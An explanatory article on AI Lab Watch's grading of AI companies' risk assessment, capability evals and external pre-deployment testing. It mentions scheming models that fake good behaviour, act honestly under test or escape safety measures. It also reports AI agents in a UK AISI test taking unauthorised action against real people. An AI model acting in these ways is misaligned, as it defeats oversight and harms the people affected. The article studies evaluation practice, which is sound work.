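# AI Lab Watch's grading of AI companies' risk assessment and external pre-deployment testing

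## What AI Lab Watch was and what it asked companies to do

AI Lab Watch was a public scorecard that graded AI companies on how they prepare for extreme risks from their own models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance, launched it on 30 April 2024, rebuilt it in spring 2025 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. By July 2025 the site, AI Lab Watch (2025), covered seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Risk assessment (roughly, whether a company finds out what its models can do before someone gets hurt) counted more towards a company's total than any other category.

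Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He collected actions that a company could take to improve safety, then looked for public evidence that each company was taking them. The year before, he had co-written a similar review with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, which checked six companies' policies against 42 practices that the UK government had recommended. For AI Lab Watch he also asked the companies questions directly. *Questions for labs* reports that an Anthropic employee sent corrections, that he changed the site accordingly, and that no other company had sent anything substantive by then.

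He had originally wanted public attention, but some weeks before the launch he decided he would not get it. He told commenters that a scorecard for the public would need criteria that more people could agree on, a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts doing the scoring. He expected someone else to build one soon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) fits that description fairly closely. It is published by an established organisation and has letter grades, a risk assessment domain and six survey questions for companies about outside testing before release.

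In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), Stein-Perlman announced that he had redone AI Lab Watch's content from scratch under the old name. He also announced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He knew of almost no other analysis of those tests. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

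### The terms

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable catastrophic harm, such as helping a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. To test a new model for this ability safely, a company can give volunteers a stand-in task, such as growing a harmless microbe from a written protocol. The choice of task depends on what experts think holds novices back. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that if experts believe novices fail because they lack wet-lab (hands-on laboratory) skills, the company should test whether the model supplies them.

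A capability evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of whether a model has a dangerous capability or is close to it. The cheap kind is a quiz, in which the company might ask the model a hundred questions about why a lab culture failed and count the right answers. An uplift experiment costs far more because it involves people. One group of novices attempts a task with only the internet, another group has the internet and the model, and the difference in their success is the uplift. This tests the main concern more directly, since a model can answer questions correctly without being able to help a beginner do the lab work.

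Elicitation means the tools, prompts, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that refuses questions about microbes will do badly on a biology quiz even if it could answer them correctly.

A threshold is the level of capability, or the test result, at which a company says it must add safeguards or stop. In the example, it might be the point where novices with the model succeed twice as often as novices without it. Companies set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Stein-Perlman said a framework consists of thresholds, a protocol for the tests, a plan for responding, and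 some form of accountability. He thought a company could write a lazy one by making the thresholds vague or very high and promising to be safe.

A system card, or model card, is the report a company publishes with a model. It usually includes safety test results, so an outsider would look there to learn how the biology test came out.

### The checklist

On the 2025 site, AI Lab Watch defined good risk assessment in two sentences. Companies should use evals and uplift experiments to find out whether their models have dangerous capabilities or how close they are, and should prepare to check whether models will act well when the stakes are high. Stein-Perlman had already worked out the testing half in detail in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post of 23 September 2024. None of the advice was new, he wrote; nobody had collected it. It comes to five requests:

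1. Test for all the major threats.
2. Elicit the model's full ability.
3. Set thresholds in advance, with a safety buffer.
4. Publish the methods and the results.
5. Offer outside evaluators access before release.

A good biology result tells a company nothing about hacking, which is the plain reason for wanting broad coverage. Besides biology and offensive hacking, Stein-Perlman listed autonomous operation and scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour in order to gain power later. He was less sure about manipulation. If companies tested for it, he wanted them to look at deception and at building false rapport, because he found shifts in political opinion a less plausible route to disaster. He also wanted tests of how well models do AI research. Skill at research is an early warning, since AI systems that speed up AI development could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.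 Where a company had no test of its own, it could borrow a good public one, and outsiders would then find the result easier to interpret. (A critic of the original scorecard had complained that its risk assessment criteria favoured scheming over biology. The September list includes both.)

The post covers elicitation in the most detail, because test results can be badly misleading without it. Google researchers took a set of cybersecurity tests that Meta had run with no elicitation, applied basic techniques, and raised the score on one class of tests from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman asked companies to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and to switch off any filters. The post also asked them to give the model tools such as a web browser, let it reason step by step, and allow it many attempts where a real attacker would have them,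 as in coding. Testers should also read the transcripts, because a model sometimes fails on a simple problem they could fix in minutes, such as a broken file path.

A company could show outsiders that it had done this well by publishing its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Stein-Perlman thought that was too much to demand. A company that kept its scaffolding secret could instead run the same model with the best open-source scaffolding and show that its own performed at least as well.

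He listed extra training on tasks similar to the test as a bonus. One reader objected that this training is a standard way to measure the most a model can do, and that a tester who skips it may not really want to find out. The reader seems right about stolen models, because a thief who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can train the model on anything.

Thresholds matter because a company that decides what counts as dangerous only after seeing its results can rationalize nearly any result. Stein-Perlman gave another reason in *What AI companies should do* (2024), which is that people who expect warning signs and people who don't can both accept a rule that takes effect only if the signs appear. He acknowledged that turning "could help a novice make a weapon" into a test score is hard. A company that can't do it could at least name a lower score that triggers a new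 risk assessment, or commit to a cautious upper limit.

The safety buffer is the gap between the score that triggers the alarm and the level that is actually dangerous. It allows for capabilities that testers failed to bring out and for better techniques found later, and it can also give a company some months of warning. The buffer has to be large enough for the testing schedule. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold. Suppose the alarm triggers only at a third of the effective compute at which the danger begins. A model at a quarter of the danger level would not trigger it, and by the next round of tests the model would be at one and a half times the danger level. The alarm therefore has to trigger while the model is almost certainly still more than a factor of six below the danger level. DeepMind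 researchers had tentatively proposed an alarm that would trigger when a model was likely *within* a factor of six, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this was the wrong way round.

A wide buffer also lets a company save money on testing. If a model is nowhere near dangerous, a full trial with novices is expensive and may only produce scores near zero. The company can use an easier test instead, as long as that test is sure to give warning before the model becomes dangerous. Once the model might be close to dangerous, the company needs to have the full test ready to run or be prepared to pause until it is.

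All this assumes that the company argues its model is safe because it *can't* do the dangerous thing. By August 2025 that was changing for biology. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) describes companies relying instead on classifiers, which are programs that block harmful answers, and on security against theft of the model's weights. These companies have to show that their safeguards work, and a low quiz score is no longer much evidence of safety.

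The case for publishing tests is that outsiders can then check whether they are any good and suggest improvements, and other companies can adopt them. Publishing results also makes it harder for a company to misread its own evidence without anyone noticing. For an uplift experiment, Stein-Perlman wanted enough detail for a third party to repeat it if given access to the model. He saw two drawbacks to publishing. A biology test may contain dangerous information, and answers that go online can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. He proposed sharing sensitive tests privately with governments, other companies and evaluators, and publishing a small, roughly random sample.

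External evaluators are independent bodies that run their own capability evaluations. Stein-Perlman named METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Their work could improve a company's risk assessment and hold the company to account, and he thought that governments knowing what the models can do was valuable in itself. He asked companies to give evaluators pre-deployment access (access before public release) to a model without its refusals and filters, and to let them publish what they find. He also wanted companies to show their risk assessments and release plans to external auditors once AI can triple the pace of research. The auditors would then publish their own estimate of the risk.

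### When to test

When a company should run a test depends on the threat. Someone could steal a model's weights before training ends, so tests for that risk belong during training. A scheming model might try to escape or interfere with safety measures once staff start using it inside the company, so tests for scheming should come before internal use. Customers can start misusing a model when it is released publicly, so the biology test in the example has to come before then.

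Testing should continue after release, because the company keeps training the model and both the company and its many users, who have plenty of time, find better ways to use it. A model that was no help to a novice in January may be some help in June even if only the tools around it have changed. Stein-Perlman suggested repeating the tests every three months, other things being equal, and more often if progress is fast or the risk is high. Frequent tests can partly substitute for a wide buffer, and vice versa. A company may even test an unfinished version of a model if its buffer is large enough to cover whatever the last stage of training adds.

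METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) draws on randomised controlled trials, which are uplift experiments that assign people to groups at random. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, but companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from finishing a model to releasing it. The most informative version of the biology test is therefore the least likely to be ready in time.

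Stein-Perlman later came to doubt this part of the standard. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its time for safety testing, he criticised the company for breaking its commitments, but he was no longer sure that companies should be asked to run detailed tests before every public release. He thought a company might do as well, with less burden, by running the slow tests once the model is finished, even if the release comes first. To compensate, it would keep a safety buffer and use stricter filters in the early period, when it knows least about the risk. He added that OpenAI wasn't doing this either.

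The checklist has a larger gap, which Stein-Perlman acknowledged. It covers how a company should go about testing, but not whether any particular test measures what it should. A company could meet all five items with a biology quiz that has little to do with what a novice can manage in a laboratory. Stein-Perlman wrote, "One good eval is better than lots of bad evals", but he had not worked out which evals were good. He thought that what he had left out might well matter more than the checklist.

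## Checking a company's own tests and the safety claims built on them

Anyone can use a company's system card to check much of its testing, including whether the testers brought out everything the model can do, what result would have counted as dangerous, and whether the actual result supports the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on these points, with longer notes on his companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. Other companies published little for him to examine. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biology and hacking, but Stein-Perlman found that it had shared no results.

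His examples mostly hold up against the companies' own reports, though he overstates one of them.

### Did the testers bring out the model's full ability?

Meta's hacking tests are the clearest failure. In 2024 Meta published a set called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. On one class of tests, where the model has to find input that overruns a program's memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, found that Meta had given the model a whole source file and made it reply at once with a single string of input, without writing out any reasoning.

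Glazunov and Brand let the model reason, gave it a debugger and a Python interpreter, and checked its answers automatically. The model scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. When they repeated Meta's original prompt twenty times, the score reached 0.20, so most of the gain came from the tools and the reasoning.

But the jump from 5% to 100% is the best case. On a second class of tests, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 to 0.76, but some of the test programs had an easy flaw Meta hadn't intended, and without that flaw the model reached 0.55. A weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained almost nothing from the tools on the first class. Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed to improve substantially before they would matter to working security researchers. Stein-Perlman agreed that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but he complained that Meta couldn't have known this from its own tests.

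His next example is RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means matching a good human solution. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, so the scores differed more between testers (0.30) than between models (0.03).

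Anthropic had already written that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable because of differences in internal infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed this meant that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He said there might be an acceptable reason for that, but wanted Anthropic to explain it.

Google's results on the same benchmark suggest another explanation. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then recalculated the score by METR's method, which gives the model a fixed amount of time, lets it split that time into many attempts and counts the best one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new score as 0.73 (Stein-Perlman gives about 0.72). Since the model hadn't changed, a different scoring method can produce a bigger gap than the one between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic's tools may therefore have been better than its score suggests.

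Google corrected the table but not the text, which still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google cited this "poor median performance" to argue that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research much. That conclusion may well hold after the correction, though nobody could have worked that out from the card. Google had set its alert threshold for this test above the human level because it considered short, self-contained tasks especially easy for AI.

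### What ten attempts do to a score

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, and so about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A company testing this model would report 10% if it allowed one attempt and about 65% if it allowed ten.

This assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. Another model might solve two tasks out of twenty every time and never solve the other eighteen. It would also score 10% on one attempt, but it would still score 10% after ten. The two models get the same single-attempt score, although the first is much closer to being able to do all twenty tasks.

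Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts because it expected that a model that passes 10% of the time could easily be improved. Stein-Perlman agreed with that reasoning and criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for later allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI allowed twelve attempts at hacking challenges but often only one at tasks related to self-improvement.

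The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on whether the user can quickly recognise success. A hacker sees at once whether an attack worked, and a researcher can run ten versions of a program and keep the fastest. A novice with ten laboratory protocols, nine of them wrong, may lose weeks on each. Allowing several attempts therefore makes sense for hacking and AI research, and Stein-Perlman's criticism is fair. Allowing several on a biology test would exaggerate the danger.

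The two companies did better on refusals. According to the Future of Life Institute, both tested helpful-only models, though neither reported extra training on tasks like those in the tests. OpenAI called its results a lower bound on what its models can do. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post went further, saying that anyone who couldn't get Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws had a "skill issue" and that he had done it himself.

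### What result would have counted as dangerous?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biology capabilities and needed stronger safeguards. It said that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" and didn't need them. Anthropic listed thresholds for many individual tests, which is more than OpenAI or Google did. But Stein-Perlman found that it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. He called two of the thresholds absurd, one for the uplift experiment and one for a quiz on bioweapons. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but being less capable doesn't make it safe.

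For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was saturated (models scored too near the top) and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test, but did not mention its earlier statement.

A commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a high score overstates how useful a model would be in real life because current tests don't require it to remember much over a long project or to learn as it goes. He has a point, since a person making a weapon needs months of help and a quiz question takes a minute. But he couldn't see why, on that view, Anthropic had treated the other model as dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe, and if the scores mean so little, they can't show that Sonnet 4 is safe either.

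The hacking thresholds were even vaguer. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges but didn't say what success rate would be sufficient, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Anthropic said its key indicators included three simulated networks, but reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on them than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

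Google handled this better. It had set an alert to trigger well below the level it considered dangerous, and Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered it after solving 4 of 12 hard challenges. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. But it didn't publish the score that triggers the alert or the score at which it would consider the model dangerous.

### Does the result support the conclusion?

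In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Crossing that line would have meant a rating of High and a formal report on safeguards. OpenAI ran four biology tests. On the first, a set of long questions about making a biological threat, it said scores were close to the maximum the test could usefully measure. It compared the other three with human scores:

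| Test | Human scores | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 40% average | Above the average |
| Repairing faulty lab protocols, written answers | 42% for the median expert, 54% for experts' consensus answers | Only a helpful-only version with web browsing beat the median; none reached the consensus |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for consensus answers | Between the two |

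Stein-Perlman wrote that on these three tests OpenAI's results matched or substantially beat the expert baseline. That is too strong for the protocol test, where most versions of o3 did worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. But he was right on his main point, that OpenAI didn't say what scores would have put o3 over the threshold, or how it got from these scores to "on the cusp". *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* had raised a similar problem about o1-preview, an earlier model that OpenAI released while it was still developing a hands-on laboratory test.

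OpenAI's choice of test format also hid o3's improvement over the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, on which both models scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. It published that recommendation after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. On the harder version, o3 scored 44%, o1 scored 35%, and expert virologists average about 22%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* likewise found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions.

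None of this proves that a novice with o3 could make a pathogen. The commenter's point about real-world usefulness applies here too. OpenAI could have argued it, but would have had to name the practical skill that a novice still lacked and show that o3 didn't supply it.

Google's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It published results on six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry and compared them only with older Gemini models. In Google's own account, these tests work in one direction: a model that can't answer the questions is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. A high score therefore gives no reassurance. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. (For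 virology, the comparison flatters Gemini, because the humans took the harder version.)

Google's conclusion therefore depended on open-ended questions, which its experts judged by hand. Google described the method but gave no scores. "Consistently or completely" is also a generous standard, since a model could help with most of the steps most of the time without meeting it.

Stein-Perlman noted that by late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Those statements also covered newer models, so they don't show that the spring claims were false, but they suggest that the margin had been thin.

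### xAI's missed date and its framework

xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed the date. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that credits a watchdog group, The Midas Project, with noticing. The draft had at least contained example thresholds for biology and hacking tests, such as 15% on the virology test and 30% on a set of professional hacking challenges.

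xAI (2025) dropped them from the finished framework, published on 20 August, but kept two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. The draft had given the 50% limit only as an example.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI used the MASK result as its test for loss of control. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the result has almost nothing to do with loss of control, because a model with secret goals would behave honestly in a test so that the company would release it. xAI's limit on lying was also looser than it sounded, because evasive answers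 don't count as lies. An older model, Grok 2, could therefore lie in 63% of cases and be honest in only 14%.

xAI had conceded part of this in the framework, where it wrote that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises one. It had also accepted that Grok 4 was strong in biology and chemistry, so safety depended on its safeguards. Stein-Perlman tried them. A week after xAI said they were in place, Grok 4 still complied when he asked directly for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. Some time later it stopped doing so. He wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards, since a low answer rate on a fixed list of questions says little about a user who has found a trick that always works.

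xAI's report on Grok 4 originally cited testing by the UK AI Security Institute to support its claim that the model was below a human professional at hacking. Within two days, xAI had removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but the report still attributed the claim to outside testing.

About a week after publishing its framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. A follow-up comment on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the framework's limit had no exceptions for weaker models or for coding. The Information reported the breach just after California passed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

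xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 30 December with one written to comply with that law, and xAI (2026) issued another that took effect on 30 June 2026. The problem of weakening promises goes beyond xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had loosened key commitments while their models grew more powerful.

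### A reporting standard and a 2026 system card

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the reporting of chemical and biological tests with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria. They developed it with advice from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. The checklist covers only how a test is described, so a company could meet every criterion and still have run a bad test.

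Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and sent each company their assessment for comment. Google fully or partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any one test, and Anthropic no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI did so for 11 of 20 on the protocol test and 8 of 22 on the long questions. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had found something similar using a less systematic method.

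They acknowledged that a company may have good reasons to withhold details of its elicitation, which would help attackers or competitors, and to prefer an overall judgement to fixed cut-offs. They suggested that the company could show the details to an independent third party, who would then confirm publicly that the work was sound. They also suggested that a company could name in advance the kind of evidence that would worry it, without binding itself to act on any one score.

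Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain what would change their minds, while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort. He also doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit, which supports his doubt, but Google's response to its hacking alarm is evidence against it.

OpenAI's 2026 system card *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* shows how the claims have changed. It covers a biology model that OpenAI built by training GPT-5.5 further. The extra training shows some of what a specialist could elicit from the original model, and OpenAI reports that useful biology skills did improve. OpenAI rated the new model High for biology and chemistry, the level that o3 had supposedly just missed, and below Critical, the next level up.

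OpenAI admits the danger when it rates a model High, so that rating needs little defence. The claim that the model is below Critical now needs evidence, and knowledge tests can't provide much of it. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off, and those versions beat every expert score on its knowledge tests. Results on longer tasks, where the model has to act, were strong but less conclusive. Any remaining gap below Critical would have to show up on those harder tasks.

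## Checking whether outsiders tested models before release

The last item on the checklist is testing by an outside body before a model's release, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. Most leading companies can say that outsiders have tried their models, but this could mean that a biologist spent a day or so typing questions into a chatbot or that a specialist team ran tests that took years of work to build. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch looked for tests by specialist teams and found only one company that had recently allowed any.

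### What counts as an outside test

Stein-Perlman distinguished external red-teaming from external evaluation. In red-teaming, a company shares its model with several people who know a dangerous field, such as bioengineering. Each spends about 10 hours trying to get the model to do something dangerous, without a fixed plan. In external evaluation, the company shares the model with people who specialize in drawing out what models can do. They run partly automated test suites that took them about 10,000 hours to develop.

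The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one is time spent with the model and the other is time spent building tests. The difference still matters when a model does badly, because a bioengineer may know exactly what a weapon-maker needs but not how to give a model tools or fix a broken prompt. Improvised sessions are also hard to repeat on the next model. One reader thought red-teaming could work better than METR's tests if companies ran it as an open competition, but worried that this would train many developers to do harm with AI.

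An evaluator also needs more access than customers get. Many customers will have months to experiment, so if an evaluator with ordinary access fails to get a dangerous answer in two weeks, some customer may still get one later. The failure is much stronger evidence that customers will fail too if the evaluator had no filters or refusals to get past. To judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, the evaluator needs even deeper access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

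In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman wrote that outside testers should at least get a helpful-only model with no filters that is almost as powerful as the final version, with fine-tuning access as a bonus. He also suggested that companies either switch off each safeguard during outside tests or publicly claim that users can't get round it, because a safeguard may stop a bioengineer who has 10 hours but not a skilled criminal with more time.

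Evaluators should be free to publish, too, because otherwise nobody else will know if the company ignores what they found.

### The May 2024 audit

Many people in AI safety believed that METR had continuing relationships with the big companies and saw their models before release. Stein-Perlman reported that this was wrong. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. He went through what each company said it was doing:

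| Company | External evaluation before release | Red-teaming and stated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, apparently including the UK government's institute | Extensive red-teaming of Gemini; planned to "explore" a role for third parties |
| Anthropic | Nothing current; shared Claude 2 with METR in 2023 | Red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; mentioned external audits only in early thoughts about a future safety level |
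| OpenAI | Nothing current; shared GPT-4 with METR in 2023 | Extensive red-teaming of GPT-4; promised independent audits of its risk scorecard |
| Meta | None reported | Red-teaming for weapons risks |
| Microsoft | None reported | Said it was building up capacity for red-teaming |

OpenAI said in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would say more later that year. As far as Stein-Perlman knew, it never did, apart from mentioning that it had shared GPT-4 with METR.

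DeepMind was the exception, but it gave outside groups only limited access. They couldn't fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra or Gemini 1.5 Pro or remove either model's safety training, and the filters on 1.0 Ultra stayed on. Stein-Perlman's first version of the audit missed the testing of 1.5 Pro, and he corrected it after Mary Phuong of DeepMind pointed out the error. Google had reported that the groups had a February 2024 version of 1.5 Pro for several weeks and could turn its filters down or off. Some groups worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week, and Google paid them.

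The audit relied on public information, so it may have missed some tests. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, and by that October it said it had done several such tests. One commenter had heard privately, from people at AISI and at OpenAI or Anthropic, that DeepMind wasn't the only company sharing models. If so, the companies were doing better than public information suggested, but outsiders couldn't check.

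By September 2024 Stein-Perlman thought all three leading companies were doing poorly at sharing models with outside evaluators. He considered DeepMind the worst, even though he ranked it first for testing overall in the same post. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had just made testing agreements with the US government's institute, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates to August 2024. DeepMind's agreement came in 2026.

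### What companies had promised

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. In spring 2024 Politico reported that only DeepMind had given the UK institute access before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, concluded in its newsletter that nobody should trust companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

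Stein-Perlman doubted that the companies had made a specific commitment. He suspected that Politico and the government's own press releases were repeating a misunderstanding of a summit session on safety testing, whose published statement didn't commit the companies to anything specific. The newsletter's side replied that the companies had been quoted in the coverage and hadn't disputed the agreement. On that view, there was probably a verbal agreement, and the companies had violated its spirit but hadn't broken a written commitment.

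Neither side could produce a text of the alleged promise, so the charge that the companies broke it is weak. The companies still deserve some blame for letting the confusion last, since they must have known what people believed they had agreed to. Another commenter suggested in their defense that it would have been awkward to contradict a prime minister in public while still negotiating with his officials.

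The written commitments required less. All the notable American companies joined the 2023 White House commitments, which included external red-teaming on subjects such as biology, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. A company could do this red-teaming without letting an evaluator run a test suite.

The British and South Korean governments announced further commitments from AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. They also endorsed external red-teaming. A company that held some red-teaming sessions and said it used no outside evaluators could therefore claim to have complied.

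### Why companies held back

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as an American company, it should answer to American regulators. Others worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases. Stein-Perlman accepted that sharing a model early could leak its release date or abilities, or produce embarrassing examples of it misbehaving.

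Stein-Perlman was less convinced that sharing models with evaluators is hard. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". He could see why deep access might be difficult to arrange, but not why it was hard to let evaluators use a model through the same kind of connection as customers, with the filters off. A commenter who described the work from METR's side blamed more ordinary problems, which were a real burden but sound temporary. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models just when METR needed them to work reliably, and both organisations kept changing their contact people.

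Later, an Anthropic employee argued that no third party could yet do a proper audit and called the idea a "fabricated option". He cited METR's statement that it hadn't audited the companies. A critic replied that METR had blamed confidentiality agreements and insufficient access, both of which Anthropic could change.

A METR employee then conceded that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough tests of every leading company's models at short notice. But the employee thought companies' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. METR could also do less demanding work, such as reviewing a company's test plans or placing an observer inside the company. The employee's account seems more persuasive, because a company can offer access even if METR is sometimes too busy to use it. In such cases, the employee said, METR would expect to take the blame for the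 missing test.

Another reader reported that someone at one of the companies had called outside evaluators very slow and said the company was "far better" at bringing out its own models' abilities. METR's higher RE-Bench score for Claude is some evidence against the second claim, even if the scoring method explains part of the gap.

Outside testing has since proved to have a more serious drawback. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it later tightened the security of its tests. An evaluator that receives a powerful model without safeguards therefore needs to be able to contain it.

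### How much access evaluators get

External testing was already better in late 2024 than the audit had found. AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. For later models, outsiders could ask how long the testers had with the model and what they could do with it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a common way to describe this. They separated access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model comes in three depths:

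- **Black-box:** testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, though the company may remove the filters or supply a helpful-only version.
- **Grey-box:** testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- **White-box:** testers can examine and change the model's internal state in full.

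To find out how often a model would give a certain short answer, a black-box tester has to ask the same question many times and count, while a grey-box tester can read the probability directly. White-box testers can also find abilities that questioning can't reveal. Deeper access is also riskier for the company, since someone could use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting what each tester can see.

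They defined three levels, AL1 to AL3, by depth of access and amount of information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they thought might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models much more capable than earlier ones. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest advances or when the decision to release depends on the tests.

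The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and argued that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems because they can't build new tests or rerun failed ones. During longer testing, however, the company may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

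The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' practices in more detail, partly from their own survey answers. The table gives its findings on the five companies that reported some outside testing, with the length of Anthropic's access taken from Charnock and colleagues:

| Company and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early version of the model | After company review |
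| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only, no filters | Needs approval for results from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only, no filters | After company review |
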